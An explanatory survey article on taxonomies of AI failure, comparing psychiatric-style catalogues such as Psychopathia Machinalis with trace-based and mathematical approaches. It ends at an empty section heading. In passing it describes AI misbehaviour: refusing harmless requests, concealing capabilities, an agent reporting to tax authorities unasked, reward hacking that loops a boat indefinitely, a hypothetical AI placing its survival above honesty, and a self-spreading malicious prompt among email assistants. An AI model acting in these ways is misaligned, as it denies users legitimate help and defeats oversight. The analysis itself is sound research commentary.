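# Machine cognitive pathologies: classifying hallucination, loops, groupthink and other AI failures

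## What it means to classify AI failures as cognitive pathologies

A machine cognitive pathology is a persistent, patterned failure of an artificial intelligence (AI) system that researchers describe by analogy with a disorder of human thinking. The analogy does not imply that the machine is ill or conscious. Some researchers have modelled their catalogues of these failures on psychiatric manuals, while others have based their categories on the records that AI systems produce as they work.

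Three hypothetical but ordinary cases illustrate these failures. A student asks a chatbot for studies of a drug's side effects, and one of the references it gives has plausible authors and page numbers but does not exist. A program told to rename the files in a folder finishes the job, then keeps repeating it until someone stops it. Four programs discuss an arithmetic problem. One starts with the right answer, and the other three share a wrong one. After two rounds of messages, all four agree on the wrong answer.

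The non-existent reference is a hallucination, which is output that presents false or unsupported content as true. Some authors prefer the term "confabulation". The endless renaming is a loop, in which a system repeats text, reasoning or actions that no longer advance the task. The discussion that ends in a shared mistake looks like groupthink, in which a group settles on an answer without weighing dissent or the evidence its members hold.

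All these cases involve a language model, a program that developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then usually train further to answer questions and follow instructions. An agent is a language model that acts over many steps to complete a task, using tools such as a web search or a file editor. In a multi-agent system, several agents exchange messages, often in separate roles such as planner and checker. An agent's execution trace is the full record of its messages, reasoning and tool calls during a task. Someone who looks only at the folder of files can see that the agent kept renaming them, but the trace may also show whether the file editor ever reported that the job was done.

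Researchers try to classify failure modes, which are recurring ways of going wrong, rather than single errors. A system that invents a reference once has made an error, but if it does so whenever a search returns nothing, it has a failure mode.

### Sorting by symptom, cause or place

A taxonomy of AI failures differs from a list because it has rules for deciding which category a case belongs to, including cases that seem to belong to two. For example, if an agent repeats one false statement in forty consecutive messages, both "hallucination" and "loop" fit. A rule for such cases could allow both labels, rank them, or go by whichever problem came first. When the categories are disorders, as in medicine, the taxonomy is called a nosology.

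The rules in turn depend on what the taxonomy sorts by. The invented reference, for example, could come from an agent whose literature search timed out and returned nothing, but whose model wrote a reference anyway. A second program, meant to check references, might look only at their format and let this one through. A plain chatbot with no search tool could also produce the same false reference, word for word.

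| Sorting by | Agent whose search timed out | Chatbot with no search tool |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom | Hallucination | Hallucination |
| Cause | Missing search results | Answering from training alone, without grounds |
| Place | Search tool and checking step | The model itself |

Sorting by symptom needs the least evidence, because the output is enough. *Psychopathia Machinalis* (2025), a catalogue of 32 dysfunctions on the psychiatric model, mainly uses this method. Sorting by place needs the trace and some knowledge of how the parts fit together. Sorting by cause needs the most evidence. The search timeout came before the false reference, but that does not prove the timeout caused it. An engineer would have to run the task again with the search working and check whether the false reference disappears, preferably many times, because language models often give different answers to the same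 request.

The extra work helps in choosing a repair. Retrying after a failed search might fix the agent but would do nothing for the chatbot, even though both have the same symptom.

*Emerging Cyber-Security Issues of Autonomy and the Psychopathology of Intelligent Machines* (2015), by the AI researcher David Atkinson, was an early attempt to classify faults by where they arise. It groups them by function: goals, reasoning, planning, knowledge and learning. One fault under goals is "indifference", in which the system drops a goal that a human gave it because other goals rank higher, because it lacks the competence, or because the goal seems irrelevant. Atkinson attributes this apparent apathy to a conflict between goals, which suggests looking for a repair in the procedure that settles such conflicts. MAST, a taxonomy that researchers later derived from the traces of multi-agent systems,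 also classifies failures partly by where in the work they arise.

### Groupthink among people

Unlike the other two labels, groupthink comes with a theory of human behaviour. In his 1971 article *Groupthink*, Irving Janis asked how President Kennedy's able advisers could have approved the Bay of Pigs invasion, the failed American-backed landing in Cuba in 1961. He studied hundreds of documents on that decision and others, including the lack of preparation for the attack on Pearl Harbor and the escalation of the Vietnam War. He concluded that in a close-knit group, the search for agreement can override realistic appraisal of the alternatives.

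Janis listed eight symptoms of groupthink. Members share an illusion of invulnerability, explain away warnings, take the group's morality for granted and hold crude stereotypes of their opponents. They pressure doubters, censor themselves and mistake silence for unanimity. Some appoint themselves "mindguards" and keep unwelcome information from the leader. Arthur Schlesinger's experience as a presidential adviser shows several of these symptoms. He set out strong objections to the Bay of Pigs invasion in a memorandum but barely raised them in the meetings. Robert Kennedy took him aside at a party and told him not to push it. At the most crucial meeting, the president went round the table for votes but did not call on Schlesinger.

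What Janis meant was more particular than fear of speaking up. The more accepted people feel in a group, the less they need to fear punishment for dissent, so one might expect close groups to argue more freely. He held that groupthink increases with closeness all the same, because the members have made the group's norms their own and suppress their doubts without deliberately choosing to. (Schlesinger is not the cleanest example of this. He knew what his objections were and had put them on paper.)

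By one account, groupthink theory has done badly in experiments. *Groupthink* (2022), by the management scholar Ramon Aldag, describes Won-Woo Park's test of 23 relationships that the theory predicts. Two came out as predicted, and seven were statistically significant in the opposite direction. Aldag also pointed out that Janis reserved the word for cases with practically all the symptoms, the conditions that lead to them and the poor decision-making that follows. Popular usage is much looser. Esser's *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (1998) is more favourable and credits the theory with generating a small but growing body of research, though this shows that the theory was useful to researchers more than that it is true.

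A finding of "groupthink" among AI agents therefore cannot rely on Janis's theory for an explanation, and it does not require assuming that four copies of a program feel loyalty to one another. Aldag did not object to using the word simply for too much reliance on agreement, provided that examples of this are not taken as support for the full theory. This looser sense is the one that can apply to machines.

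Even the looser sense requires that the members influence each other. In the arithmetic example, one agent had the right answer and gave it up after reading the others' messages. If all four had produced the wrong answer before exchanging messages, their agreement would be a case of homogeneity, meaning similar behaviour that arises in separate models or agents without one influencing another. Agents that run on the same model can easily make the same mistakes. The final answers look identical in both situations, so an evaluator has to know what each agent answered before the discussion to tell them apart.

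### From robopsychology to a manual of machine disorders

The idea that machines might need a psychologist comes from fiction. Isaac Asimov coined the word "robopsychology" for the stories later collected in *I, Robot*, in which the robopsychologist Susan Calvin works out why robots behave strangely.

Atkinson also began with fiction, playfully discussing examples of robots run amok. The best known is HAL 9000, the ship's computer that kills its crew in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Atkinson attributes HAL's behavior to conflicting instructions rather than madness. HAL has a secret, top-priority goal of investigating an alien monolith and a default policy of protecting the crew. When the two conflict, it relaxes the default. Planning software cannot guarantee that it will find every such conflict in advance, because an exhaustive check would take an impossible amount of computation, so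 designers use shortcuts that check the likely places. This kind of fault could occur in a real system, and Atkinson worried that an attacker could cause one deliberately.

A year later, Ashrafian (2016) took the question literally in *Can Artificial Intelligences Suffer from Mental Illness?* The article describes hypothetical military robots that report they are unable to fight, although engineers can find nothing wrong with them. One complains of a lack of energy although its battery power is normal. Another avoids combat and asks for a priest. A diagnostic system for humans gives diagnoses of depression, post-traumatic stress and psychosis. Ashrafian argued that mental illness requires consciousness, and that people would have a duty to treat such robots if they were conscious and ill.

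Behzadan, Munir and Yampolskiy (2018) extended this to engineering in *A Psychopathological Approach to Safety Engineering in AI and AGI* (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a person's). They argued that AI systems were becoming too complex for engineers to prove mathematically which states the systems could reach. The human brain is also too complex for such proofs, but psychiatrists can still work by describing disorders at the level of behaviour and thought. The paper proposed that AI safety do the same.

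Most of the paper's examples concern reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Such a program may find a behaviour that repeatedly brings high rewards but defeats its long-term objective, which the paper compares to addiction. A run of extremely negative rewards might leave it with something like depression or post-traumatic stress. The paper borrows four marks of disorder from psychopathology: deviance from the norm, distress, dysfunction, and danger to self or others. An observer can look for deviance, dysfunction and danger in a machine without taking a view on its inner life. Distress is harder to identify, and the paper does not explain what would count as distress in a program.

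The analogy with mental illness also leaves unclear whether a machine must be conscious to have a disorder. A "philosophical zombie" is an imaginary being that acts exactly like a person but has no experiences. Behzadan and his co-authors credited Ashrafian with the argument that a robot of this kind would be prone to human abnormalities because it behaves as humans do. Ashrafian actually wrote nearly the opposite, that a zombie by definition could not suffer from mental illness. The disagreement matters less to engineers than to philosophers, since a description of behaviour can be useful either way. Later catalogues have mostly used the analogy without addressing consciousness.

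Behzadan and colleagues proposed diagnosing AI disorders in two stages. Software would first detect unusual behaviour statistically, much as security software detects intruders on a network. It would then match the behaviour against a catalogue of disorders, each with its own criteria, as an AI counterpart to the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM). They proposed treating a disorder either by retraining the system in controlled conditions, similar to behavioural therapy, or by adjusting its reward signal from outside, similar to medication. They warned that a crude treatment, such as deleting harmful experiences from a system's memory, might make its behaviour worse.

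The paper proposes a research programme and reports no experiments. The "experimentally verified disorders" that were to fill the catalogue did not yet exist. The paper presents the DSM as a source of common language and standard criteria, but does not discuss psychiatrists' long debate over how good those criteria are.

### Agreement on a label and the truth of a label

That argument depends on two properties of a diagnosis, reliability and validity. Reliability is how consistently different people, or the same people on different occasions, give the same case the same label. Validity is how well a label corresponds to something real, such as a shared cause or remedy.

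Researchers often measure reliability with Cohen's kappa (κ), which corrects the agreement between two raters for the agreement they would reach by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two raters label 20 failures as hallucination, loop or groupthink and agree on 16, an observed agreement of 0.80. If each uses the three labels equally often, they would agree by chance a third of the time, so κ = (0.80 − 0.33) / 0.67 = 0.70. With so few cases, a small change in agreement shifts κ noticeably: if the raters agreed on 15 instead of 16, it would fall to about 0.63.

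The mix of cases matters too. If the same raters again agree on 16 of 20 cases, but each uses "hallucination" 18 times and the other two labels once each, chance agreement is 0.9² + 0.05² + 0.05², or about 0.815, and κ falls slightly below zero. Two raters who choose "hallucination" 90% of the time will mostly agree whatever cases they see. Raters could therefore agree on 80% of cases whether the taxonomy is useful or worthless.

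Psychiatry shows how hard it is to get good agreement on diagnoses. In *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026) sent written cases to 1,038 doctors in 19 countries, who chose from a list of 30 disorders. Two doctors reading the same case agreed 54.9% of the time, against 13.1% expected by chance, which gives 0.48 on a close relative of κ that allows for many raters. More experienced doctors did not agree significantly better. The disagreements were not random. In one case that the researchers had written to meet the criteria for schizophrenia, 41% of the doctors chose obsessive-compulsive disorder and 37% chose schizophrenia. Many doctors seem not to have applied the classification's rule for such mixtures, which gives precedence to the higher-ranking disorder, so a taxonomy can get inconsistent labels even when it has a rule for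 difficult cases.

Whether a given κ is good enough depends partly on the standards of the time. According to Boberg and colleagues, psychiatrists in the 1970s called only values above 0.7 satisfactory, while the researchers who ran the field trials for DSM-5 called anything from 0.40 to 0.59 "good". Schizophrenia had a κ of 0.46 in those trials. *The future of diagnosis in clinical neurosciences* reports a κ of 0.87 for schizophrenia in the field studies for ICD-11, the World Health Organization's current classification. A gap that wide for one diagnosis suggests that κ depends on a study's raters and cases as much as on the category itself.

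High agreement between raters would not show that the categories are valid. Thomas Insel, then director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, called the DSM "at best, a dictionary" in The Health Care Blog's *Transforming Diagnosis* (2013). He wrote that it had helped clinicians use the same terms in the same ways, but that the terms were based on a consensus about clusters of symptoms, not on any laboratory measure. He compared it to a diagnostic system based on the nature of chest pain. Doctors could always agree on the kind of pain even if the patients had different diseases. Similarly, any two raters would call both invented references in the table above hallucinations, though the two could have different causes.

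*Distinguishing Between the Validity and Utility of Psychiatric Diagnoses* (Kendell and Jablensky, 2003) calls a diagnostic category valid only if it meets one of two criteria. Either a gap with few intermediate cases separates it from its neighbours and from normality, or it rests on a known physical abnormality that clearly differs from those behind similar conditions. Down's syndrome and Huntington's disease are among the few that psychiatrists almost universally accept as valid. Kendell and Jablensky found that for most other diagnoses, researchers had either looked for the gap without success or never looked. They also noted that once a label is in an official manual, people start to treat it as a thing that explains the symptoms. It is easy to make the same mistake with machines, since saying that a model invented a reference "because it hallucinates" renames the event without explaining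 it.

Kendell and Jablensky argued that many unproven categories still have what they called utility, meaning that they carry information about the likely course of a condition and the treatments it responds to. DSM-5 similarly makes clinical usefulness its most important standard until the causes are identified. *Mental health progress requires causal diagnostic nosology and scalable causal discovery* objects that this standard is impossible to meet, because reliable predictions about treatment generally require knowing the causes. AI engineers are better placed than psychiatrists to find out which view holds for their own categories. They can copy a failing system, restore a missing search result or change an instruction in one copy, and see whether failures that share a label respond to the same repair.

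## Catalogues built by analogy with psychiatry

In August 2025 Nell Watson and Ali Hessami published *Psychopathia Machinalis*, a catalogue of 32 disorders of AI systems. It is much like the one Behzadan and colleagues had called for seven years earlier. Each disorder has a Latin name and an English one, a cluster of symptoms, diagnostic criteria, a presumed cause, a human counterpart and suggested treatments. The number appeared in headlines such as Live Science's *There are 32 different ways AI can go rogue, scientists say*, but Watson and Hessami call the list a first pass and say later work may merge or add categories.

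They call a disorder a "synthetic pathology", which they define as a persistent pattern of behaviour that departs from the system's normal or intended operation and significantly impairs its function, reliability or alignment (how closely its goals match what people intend). Isolated errors and simple bugs do not qualify. The definition leaves out distress, one of the four marks of disorder that Behzadan and colleagues took from psychopathology, so a diagnosis does not require deciding whether the machine is suffering.

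A definition like this needs an idea of health. Watson and Hessami call theirs "normative machine coherence", meaning that a system reliably keeps to its intended limits, goals and ethical constraints. This standard is easy to apply to an agent that renames files, because its intended task is clear, but harder to apply to a chatbot that refuses requests, because the developer may have intended the refusals. One of the 32 disorders, Bunkering Laconia, covers systems that withdraw into terse replies or stop responding. The example is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which began ending conversations early after a safety update. Whether that behaviour counts as a disorder depends on whose intentions define health.

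### From incidents to disorders

Watson and Hessami built the list in four stages. They first reviewed research on AI safety and ethics, cognitive science, philosophy of mind and clinical psychology. This gave them some well-known failure modes to start from, such as hallucination and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the intended task). Next they collected public reports of AI systems behaving strangely and looked for recurring patterns, triggers and effects. They then grouped the patterns using human psychopathology as a model, and arranged the groups along seven "axes", each for a different ability that can fail. Finally they revised the categories to reduce overlap. They kept a disorder only if it was persistent and patterned, significantly impaired function or alignment, and had a plausible and distinct cause specific to AI.

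| Axis | What fails | Disorders |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | Knowing | Synthetic Confabulation; Falsified Introspection; Transliminal Simulation Leakage; Spurious Pattern Hyperconnection; Cross-Session Context Shunting |
| Cognitive | Thinking | Operational Dissociation Syndrome; Obsessive-Computational Disorder; Bunkering Laconia; Goal-Genesis Delirium; Prompt-Induced Abomination; Parasymulaic Mimesis; Recursive Curse Syndrome |
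| Alignment | Following human intent | Parasitic Hyperempathy; Hypertrophic Superego Syndrome |
| Ontological | Self-concept | Hallucination of Origin; Fractured Self-Simulation; Existential Anxiety; Personality Inversion; Operational Anomie; Mirror Tulpagenesis; Synthetic Mysticism Disorder |
| Tool and interface | Acting through tools | Tool–Interface Decontextualization; Covert Capability Concealment |
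| Memetic | Resisting harmful information | Memetic Autoimmune Disorder; Symbiotic Delusion Syndrome; Contagious Misalignment Syndrome |
| Revaluation | Keeping its values | Terminal Value Rebinding; Ethical Solipsism; Meta-Ethical Drift Syndrome; Subversive Norm Synthesis; Inverse Reward Internalization; Übermenschal Ascendancy |

Many of the names need explaining. A chatbot with Hypertrophic Superego Syndrome refuses harmless requests, one with Parasitic Hyperempathy puts the user's feelings ahead of the facts, and an agent with Goal-Genesis Delirium pursues goals that nobody gave it. The axes run roughly from simple faults to grave ones. Watson and Hessami expect mostly epistemic problems in basic language models, and the worst disorders of value only in highly autonomous systems, some of them hypothetical.

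*Psychopathia Machinalis* demands a distinct cause for each disorder, which is stricter than anything in the DSM, the manual that inspired it. According to Psychiatric Times (2026), DSM-III avoided taking a position on causes because there were several conflicting theories and little data, and the committee planning a future edition is now considering whether that is still justified. AI researchers have the same difficulty, and most of the causes in *Psychopathia Machinalis* are informed guesses. For example, it attributes Obsessive-Computational Disorder to training that over-rewards verbosity and thoroughness. A developer could test this guess by training two copies of a model, rewarding length in only one, and comparing how often each gets stuck in loops.

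Watson and Hessami base many categories on a narrow set of incidents. They give one main public example for each disorder, taken from Reddit, X, Medium, Wikipedia, newspapers and research papers. Eight of the 32 examples concern the Bing chatbot in early 2023. Three of these cite the same New York Times article, once for confusing simulated emotions with reality, once for excessive empathy and once for lamenting its constraints. These are at least as likely to be one problem in a poorly constrained chatbot as three disorders, although a patient can have three diagnoses and Watson and Hessami do expect their disorders to overlap.

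Other examples are much milder than the disorder they illustrate. In Übermenschal Ascendancy, an AI discards human constraints and invents new values. The catalogue associates this disorder with self-improving superintelligence, which does not exist. The catalogue's example is a tax research agent that decided to report its findings to the tax authorities and tried to do so through outdated software interfaces.

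### Where the three familiar failures go

Hallucination has the clearest place in the catalogue. Watson and Hessami call it Synthetic Confabulation, which covers plausible falsehoods that a system presents with high confidence. Their example is a lawyer who used ChatGPT for legal research and received fictitious cases and quotations. They rate its systemic risk as low, but this rating refers to how far a failure might spread or corrupt a system from within, not to how much it harms an individual user.

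The new name is meant to allow finer sorting. A model that makes up a court case has Synthetic Confabulation, while one that makes up a childhood for itself has Hallucination of Origin, an ontological disorder. Watson and Hessami argue that this helps diagnose why an AI produces falsehoods. The two labels distinguish falsehoods by subject, but the cause could be the same, since in both cases the model may be continuing a text plausibly where it has no facts to draw on. If training a model to admit ignorance reduced both kinds of invention equally, there would be little reason to put them on separate axes.

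Medicine for AI's *Reasoning & Cognitive Disorders* lists "Hallucination Disorder" among failures of reasoning, whereas Watson and Hessami classify hallucination as a failure of knowing and put failures of reasoning on the next axis. Both catalogues start from medicine and describe the same symptom, so the medical analogy alone does not determine how to classify it.

Two entries cover loops. In Obsessive-Computational Disorder, a system gets caught in unnecessary reasoning or excessive safety checks. In Recursive Curse Syndrome, a model keeps building on its own output, which degrades into chaos. The distinction could be useful because an engineer would probably look for the fault in different places. An agent that checks the same file forty times may still write good sentences, while a model with Recursive Curse Syndrome writes worse and worse ones.

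The examples make two of the disorders hard to tell apart. Watson and Hessami put ChatGPT's endless apologies under Obsessive-Computational Disorder, and its descent into gibberish or "endless repetitions" under Recursive Curse Syndrome. An evaluator with a transcript of one apology repeated forty times could defend either label, although the first carries a low systemic risk and the second a high one. The suggested treatment doesn't distinguish them either, because the catalogue proposes the same counterpart to cognitive behavioural therapy for both, and for Synthetic Confabulation as well. In this treatment, software looks for contradictions in the model's reasoning, which a repeated apology does not contain, and developers train the model on corrected versions.

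A boat-racing program that OpenAI described in 2016 is harder still to place. It learned to circle three buoys indefinitely, crashing and catching fire, because this earned more points than finishing the course. Its symptom is a loop, but when Watson and Hessami used the case in their pilot study, they offered neither loop disorder as a diagnosis. The options were Parasitic Hyperempathy, Goal-Genesis Delirium and Inverse Reward Internalization, the last of which concerns a system that pursues the opposite of its goals. They based these options on a supposed fault in the program's goals rather than on its symptom, so the catalogue does not always classify failures by the same criterion.

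The catalogue has no entry for groupthink. The nearest is Contagious Misalignment Syndrome, the rapid spread of misalignment or hostile instructions among connected systems. Its example is an experiment in which researchers wrote a malicious prompt that copied itself from one AI email assistant to another and extracted data along the way. In the arithmetic example of the previous section, by contrast, nobody attacked the four agents and none of them had a bad goal.

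Symbiotic Delusion Syndrome comes closer in one respect, since it covers false beliefs that an AI and a user, or two AIs, reinforce in each other. It would fit if the agents kept elaborating their mistake, but it doesn't cover ignored dissent or a failure to pool what the agents knew. Those problems arise from how a discussion runs, and they can occur even if every agent in the group works normally alone. A catalogue modelled on the diagnosis of individual patients easily misses them.

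### Twelve people and twenty vignettes

Watson and Hessami tested whether people could use the labels consistently. Twelve professional colleagues answered an open invitation. Three rated themselves as novices, six as adept and three as experts. Each participant read 20 short descriptions of real incidents and picked the best of three diagnoses for each one. On average, 83.8% of the answers matched the most common answer for the incident. For one pair of experts, κ was 0.70. Watson and Hessami took the results as preliminary evidence that the framework can serve as a reliable shared vocabulary.

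The 83.8% agreement with the most common answer should be compared with about 48%, the average if all 12 people guessed among the three options. This baseline is higher than 33% because the most common answer is whatever the same 12 people chose most often, so some of them are bound to agree with it. An even split would put four of the 12 on the "most common" answer, but random choices usually split less evenly, and the largest group would contain about 5.7 people on average. If everyone could rule out the same implausible option and guessed between the other two, the baseline would be 61%.

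The participants did much better than that, so they were not guessing. Still, measuring agreement with the majority usually gives a higher figure than measuring agreement between individuals. Suppose ten people choose one diagnosis and two others each choose a different one. Then 83% agree with the majority, but only 45 of the 66 pairs, or 68%, agree with each other. Depending on how the disagreements were spread over the vignettes, an average pair in the pilot agreed between 69% and 82% of the time. The doctors in Boberg and colleagues' study reached 54.9%, but they were choosing from 30 disorders.

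The κ of 0.70 is weaker evidence. Watson and Hessami report it for only one of the three possible pairs of experts and don't explain why they chose that pair. With only 20 vignettes, the 95% confidence interval is also wide, from about 0.44 to 0.96, assuming the two experts would have agreed by chance a third of the time.

A bigger problem is the wording. Each diagnosis came with a short explanation in plain English, and many vignettes nearly repeat the explanation of one of the options:

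| Incident | Words in the vignette | Words in one of the options |
|---|---|---|
| Google's LaMDA chatbot talks about being turned off | "expressing fear of deletion" | "Expresses fear of being shut down or deleted" |
| Users give ChatGPT a rule-breaking alter ego, DAN | "malicious twin persona" | "Spawns a malicious 'evil twin' persona" |
| The agent Auto-GPT runs up large bills | "Looping Aimlessly" | "Gets stuck in useless, repetitive reasoning loops" |
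| Versions of GPT-4 justify answers already chosen | "lies about its own reasoning" | "Lies about its own reasoning process" |

At least nine of the 20 vignettes have an echo of this kind. A reader could match the phrases without knowing anything about AI.

Some vignettes also include the diagnosis. One describes a bug in a routine by AlphaDev, a DeepMind program that writes sorting code. The routine turned the list 2-1-1 into 2-1-2, and the vignette calls this a sign of "internal subagents" with conflicting goals. Nobody could infer that from a badly sorted list, but the answer sheet's explanation of Operational Dissociation Syndrome is almost identical.

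Several of the incidents hardly involve AI behaviour. In March 2023 a timing fault in a caching system, which stores data for quick reuse and is separate from the language model, let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. This fits the diagnosis Cross-Session Context Shunting, for which Watson and Hessami list "implementation bug" instead of a training cause, even though their definition excludes simple bugs. Another vignette describes faulty trading code that cost Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012. A third is about an engineer who founded a church to worship AI, and it describes no machine behaviour.

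The participants had to choose a disorder even for these cases, because "none of these" was not an option. If all 12 chose the same disorder for the church, the average agreement went up. A test that let people reject every label might have produced the same consensus, but might also have shown that the catalogue applies to fewer cases than its authors thought.

The pilot also left many of the boundaries between disorders untested. Five of the 32 disorders, including Contagious Misalignment Syndrome, never appeared among the options. Synthetic Confabulation and Hallucination of Origin never appeared together, even in the vignette about a chatbot that claimed to have grown up in Dayton, Ohio, where both would have fitted. The two loop disorders were both options once, in a vignette about Auto-GPT. But that vignette contains the word "looping", and Watson and Hessami published only the average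 over all the vignettes, so readers can't tell how well people separated the two.

### Arguments over the analogy

Watson and Hessami acknowledge much of this. They say that the framework needs extensive testing, that its seven axes overlap, and that some failures may have no human counterpart. They also insist that the analogy is only a tool for describing behaviour.

They give five reasons for using the analogy with psychiatry. Psychiatric language makes counter-intuitive behaviour easier to understand. Psychologists have centuries of experience in recognising maladaptive patterns. Researchers, developers and policymakers need a common vocabulary. Thinking about how minds go wrong may help people anticipate new failures in AI. And a structured classification can guide treatment.

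Watson and Hessami also argue that psychiatry is a better model than fault trees, the diagrams engineers use to trace a breakdown to the parts that caused it. Their reason is that psychiatrists deal with persistent patterns that emerge from a complex system as a whole. This is probably the best argument for the analogy, because a fault tree requires knowing what the parts do, and nobody yet knows what most parts of a large language model do. The argument is less persuasive for agents, which developers assemble from components with known functions. A fault tree would suit the earlier case of the timed-out literature search very well.

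The claim about easier understanding is open to doubt, because the pilot had to explain every label in plain English. The explanation "So moralistic it becomes useless/paralyzed" is easy to understand, but the name "Hypertrophic Superego Syndrome" adds little to it. A fairer test would give some participants only the psychiatric names and others only the explanations, then compare the level of agreement within each group.

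All 32 disorders came with a supposed example at publication, so the list has no track record yet of anticipating failures. Watson and Hessami do imagine a sequence of failures. An AI wrongly links its own shutdowns with certain harmless questions, develops an aversion to the questions, hides its ability to answer them, and finally decides that its survival matters more than honesty. They argue that conventional debugging might catch only the last symptom, while an engineer using their framework would trace the problem back to the first. But they wrote the story, so they already knew the first step. An engineer who saw only the last step would have to find the others in the system's records, because the names of the disorders would not identify them.

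Guiding treatment is the most valuable of the five promises. Watson and Hessami leave testing treatments to future research. Some of their entries contain practical advice, such as grounding a model's answers in reliable sources to reduce confabulation, but engineers could follow this advice without the psychiatric analogy. The classification would be worth having if it also helped them identify, for example, which falsehoods grounding would not fix.

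Watson and Hessami want psychiatric names for clarity and structure, whereas *M-CARE* (2026), a format for reporting AI failures as clinical cases, uses medical names on the grounds that they illuminate the mechanisms at work, which is a much more ambitious aim. The psychiatric categories are in dispute, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Disorder (Illness)* describes a worry that common-sense ideas about the mind may not correspond to anything scientists can study. It also gives a more conservative view, that traditional classifications have provided a common framework for research and practice. That would be a good reason to keep an established vocabulary, but a weaker reason to extend it to machines, where engineers already have words such as "hallucination" and "loop".

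Copying the form of a psychiatric manual does not guarantee agreement on diagnoses. *Model Medicine* (2026) sets out five syndromes with lettered criteria in the style of DSM-III, including a "Sycophancy-to-Subterfuge Spectrum Disorder" that ranges from mild flattery to active deception. According to the paper, this structure ensures that two clinicians examining the same data will reach the same diagnosis. Psychiatrists have had lettered criteria since 1980, but the doctors in Boberg and colleagues' study still often disagreed.

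A psychiatric syndrome is a group of symptoms that tend to occur together, and some of them may have no equivalent in a machine. *Emergence of psychopathological computations in large language models* (2025) looks for counterparts of depression and mania inside models. It leaves out disturbed sleep, because AI systems do not sleep, and apathy, because a lack of emotion is normal for them. Someone who hears that a model is "depressed" may assume it has the whole human syndrome, when only a few of the symptoms could ever appear.

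The names can also imply an inner cause that nobody has tested for. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) discusses an experiment in which GPT-4 filled in a clinical anxiety questionnaire. Its score rose after it read accounts of traumatic events and fell part of the way back after a relaxation text. A language model could produce this pattern, which resembles anxiety followed by relief, just by continuing the text in the expected way. It has learned from a great deal of writing about how people react to trauma and answer such questionnaires.

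To find out whether the scores were predictable, Schulz and Scheuber showed the materials to three language models from other developers and asked them how a person would score. All three correctly predicted the direction and size of both changes. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish an anxiety-like state from a continuation of the text. It doesn't rule out such a state either, since a model that had one would give the same answers. Schulz and Scheuber also audited 43 studies that apply psychiatric terms to machines or induce comparable states in them, and found that none had ruled out text continuation with a test designed for a machine trained on text.

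Their standard is for researchers who want to learn about human disorders from machines, which Watson and Hessami do not claim to do, but it still matters for an entry such as Existential Anxiety. The label is harmless as a description of output, since LaMDA did produce sentences about fearing being turned off. But *Psychopathia Machinalis* also gives a prognosis, that the condition "worsens with self-awareness". That prognosis makes sense only if the sentences reflect some state of the system, and a transcript cannot establish that they do.

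*Computational Dysfunction*, a January 2026 preprint, maps two deficits associated with psychopathy (a lack of automatic perspective-taking and poor learning from punishment) onto language models. It concludes that the models' harmful behaviour comes from disorders of their architecture. A resemblance to psychopathic behaviour is not enough to support this causal claim.

### Definitions in mathematics

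Two months before Watson and Hessami's catalogue appeared, the engineer Hamidou Tembine proposed replacing descriptions of this kind with mathematics. *Machine Mirages* (Tembine, 2025) lists 34 types of error that look like failures of human or animal thinking. Twenty concern what a system generates, including delusion, confabulation, exaggeration, "semantic drift" (using words in ways that move away from their normal meaning) and the "semiotic Frankenstein effect" (combining partial truths, errors and inventions into a coherent fiction). The other 14 concern how a system classifies things, such as assigning the wrong level of confidence to its answers or responding differently to the same words in different accents.

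Tembine's types do not match those in other lists neatly. "Hallucination" refers to sounds and images with a dream-like unreality. An invented reference is a "referential hallucination", but it also fits "confabulation", the invention of plausible stories without grounding. The closest types to loops are "cognitive stereotypy", in which a system echoes learned patterns with little novelty, and "semantic reheating", in which it presents old material as if it were new. Neither covers an agent that repeats an action. None of the 34 types describes a group that settles on a wrong answer.

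Tembine argues that words such as "delusion" carry a history of human experience and intention, and that their meanings become unstable when people apply them to machines. Researchers in different fields define these words in contradictory ways. Tembine wants each pathology defined mathematically, for a specific kind of system, before the terms enter academic, commercial or policy use. Tembine makes the same complaint about existing tests of hallucination. One of these, HALoGEN, breaks a model's answers into single facts and checks each against reliable sources, but Tembine objects that its categories have no formal mathematical grounding.

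Formal definitions might be easier to apply to a real output when the failure is an invented reference. Tembine's notation includes a set of verifiable real-world entities, ℰ_real, and a specific element *e* of the output, such as a cited source. One can then define a reference as invented if *e* is not in ℰ_real. The student from the earlier example could apply this definition by searching a database of medical papers, but a genuine but obscure paper might be missing from it. A genuine paper that does not support the claim would pass the test, although many people would call citing it a hallucination too.

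Other parts of the notation require more judgement. Each output has a coherence score, C, which measures how well it agrees with a body of verified facts, and must reach a minimum score, τ_C. Someone has to choose the facts, the scoring method and the minimum. If one evaluator sets the minimum at 0.7 and another at 0.8, an answer that scores 0.75 passes for the first and fails for the second. Two psychiatrists might disagree in the same way, but the evaluators can see much more easily that their disagreement comes from the different minimums.

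Tembine also gives a measure of redundancy that could serve as a test for loops. After *t* outputs, it is the average similarity of all the pairs among them:

D_avg(t) = 2 / (t(t − 1)) × the sum of sim(φ(ŷᵢ), φ(ŷⱼ)) over all pairs i < j

Here ŷᵢ is the *i*th output, φ turns it into a form that can be compared, and "sim" is the similarity of the two results. Three messages form three pairs. If the pairs' similarities are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8, the redundancy is 2/6 × 2.7, or 0.9. A program could calculate the redundancy continuously and raise an alarm when it gets too high.

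The redundancy formula would raise many false alarms. An agent that correctly renames 500 files may send 500 nearly identical messages, and its redundancy will be about the same as that of an agent that renames one file 500 times. The formula leaves out whether the folder changes as intended, which is the difference between the two agents. Tembine also first defines the symbol φ as an operator for style or tone, but then uses it for embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Under the first definition, two messages in the same tone could count as repetitive even if they said different things.

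Tembine also wants to measure the risk of each pathology with an expectile, a kind of average that can give large losses more weight than small ones, so that the measure accounts for both rare disasters and frequent minor faults. To calculate it for invented references, an evaluator would need records of real failures that show how often a system produces such references and how much harm they do.

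## Case reports and incident records

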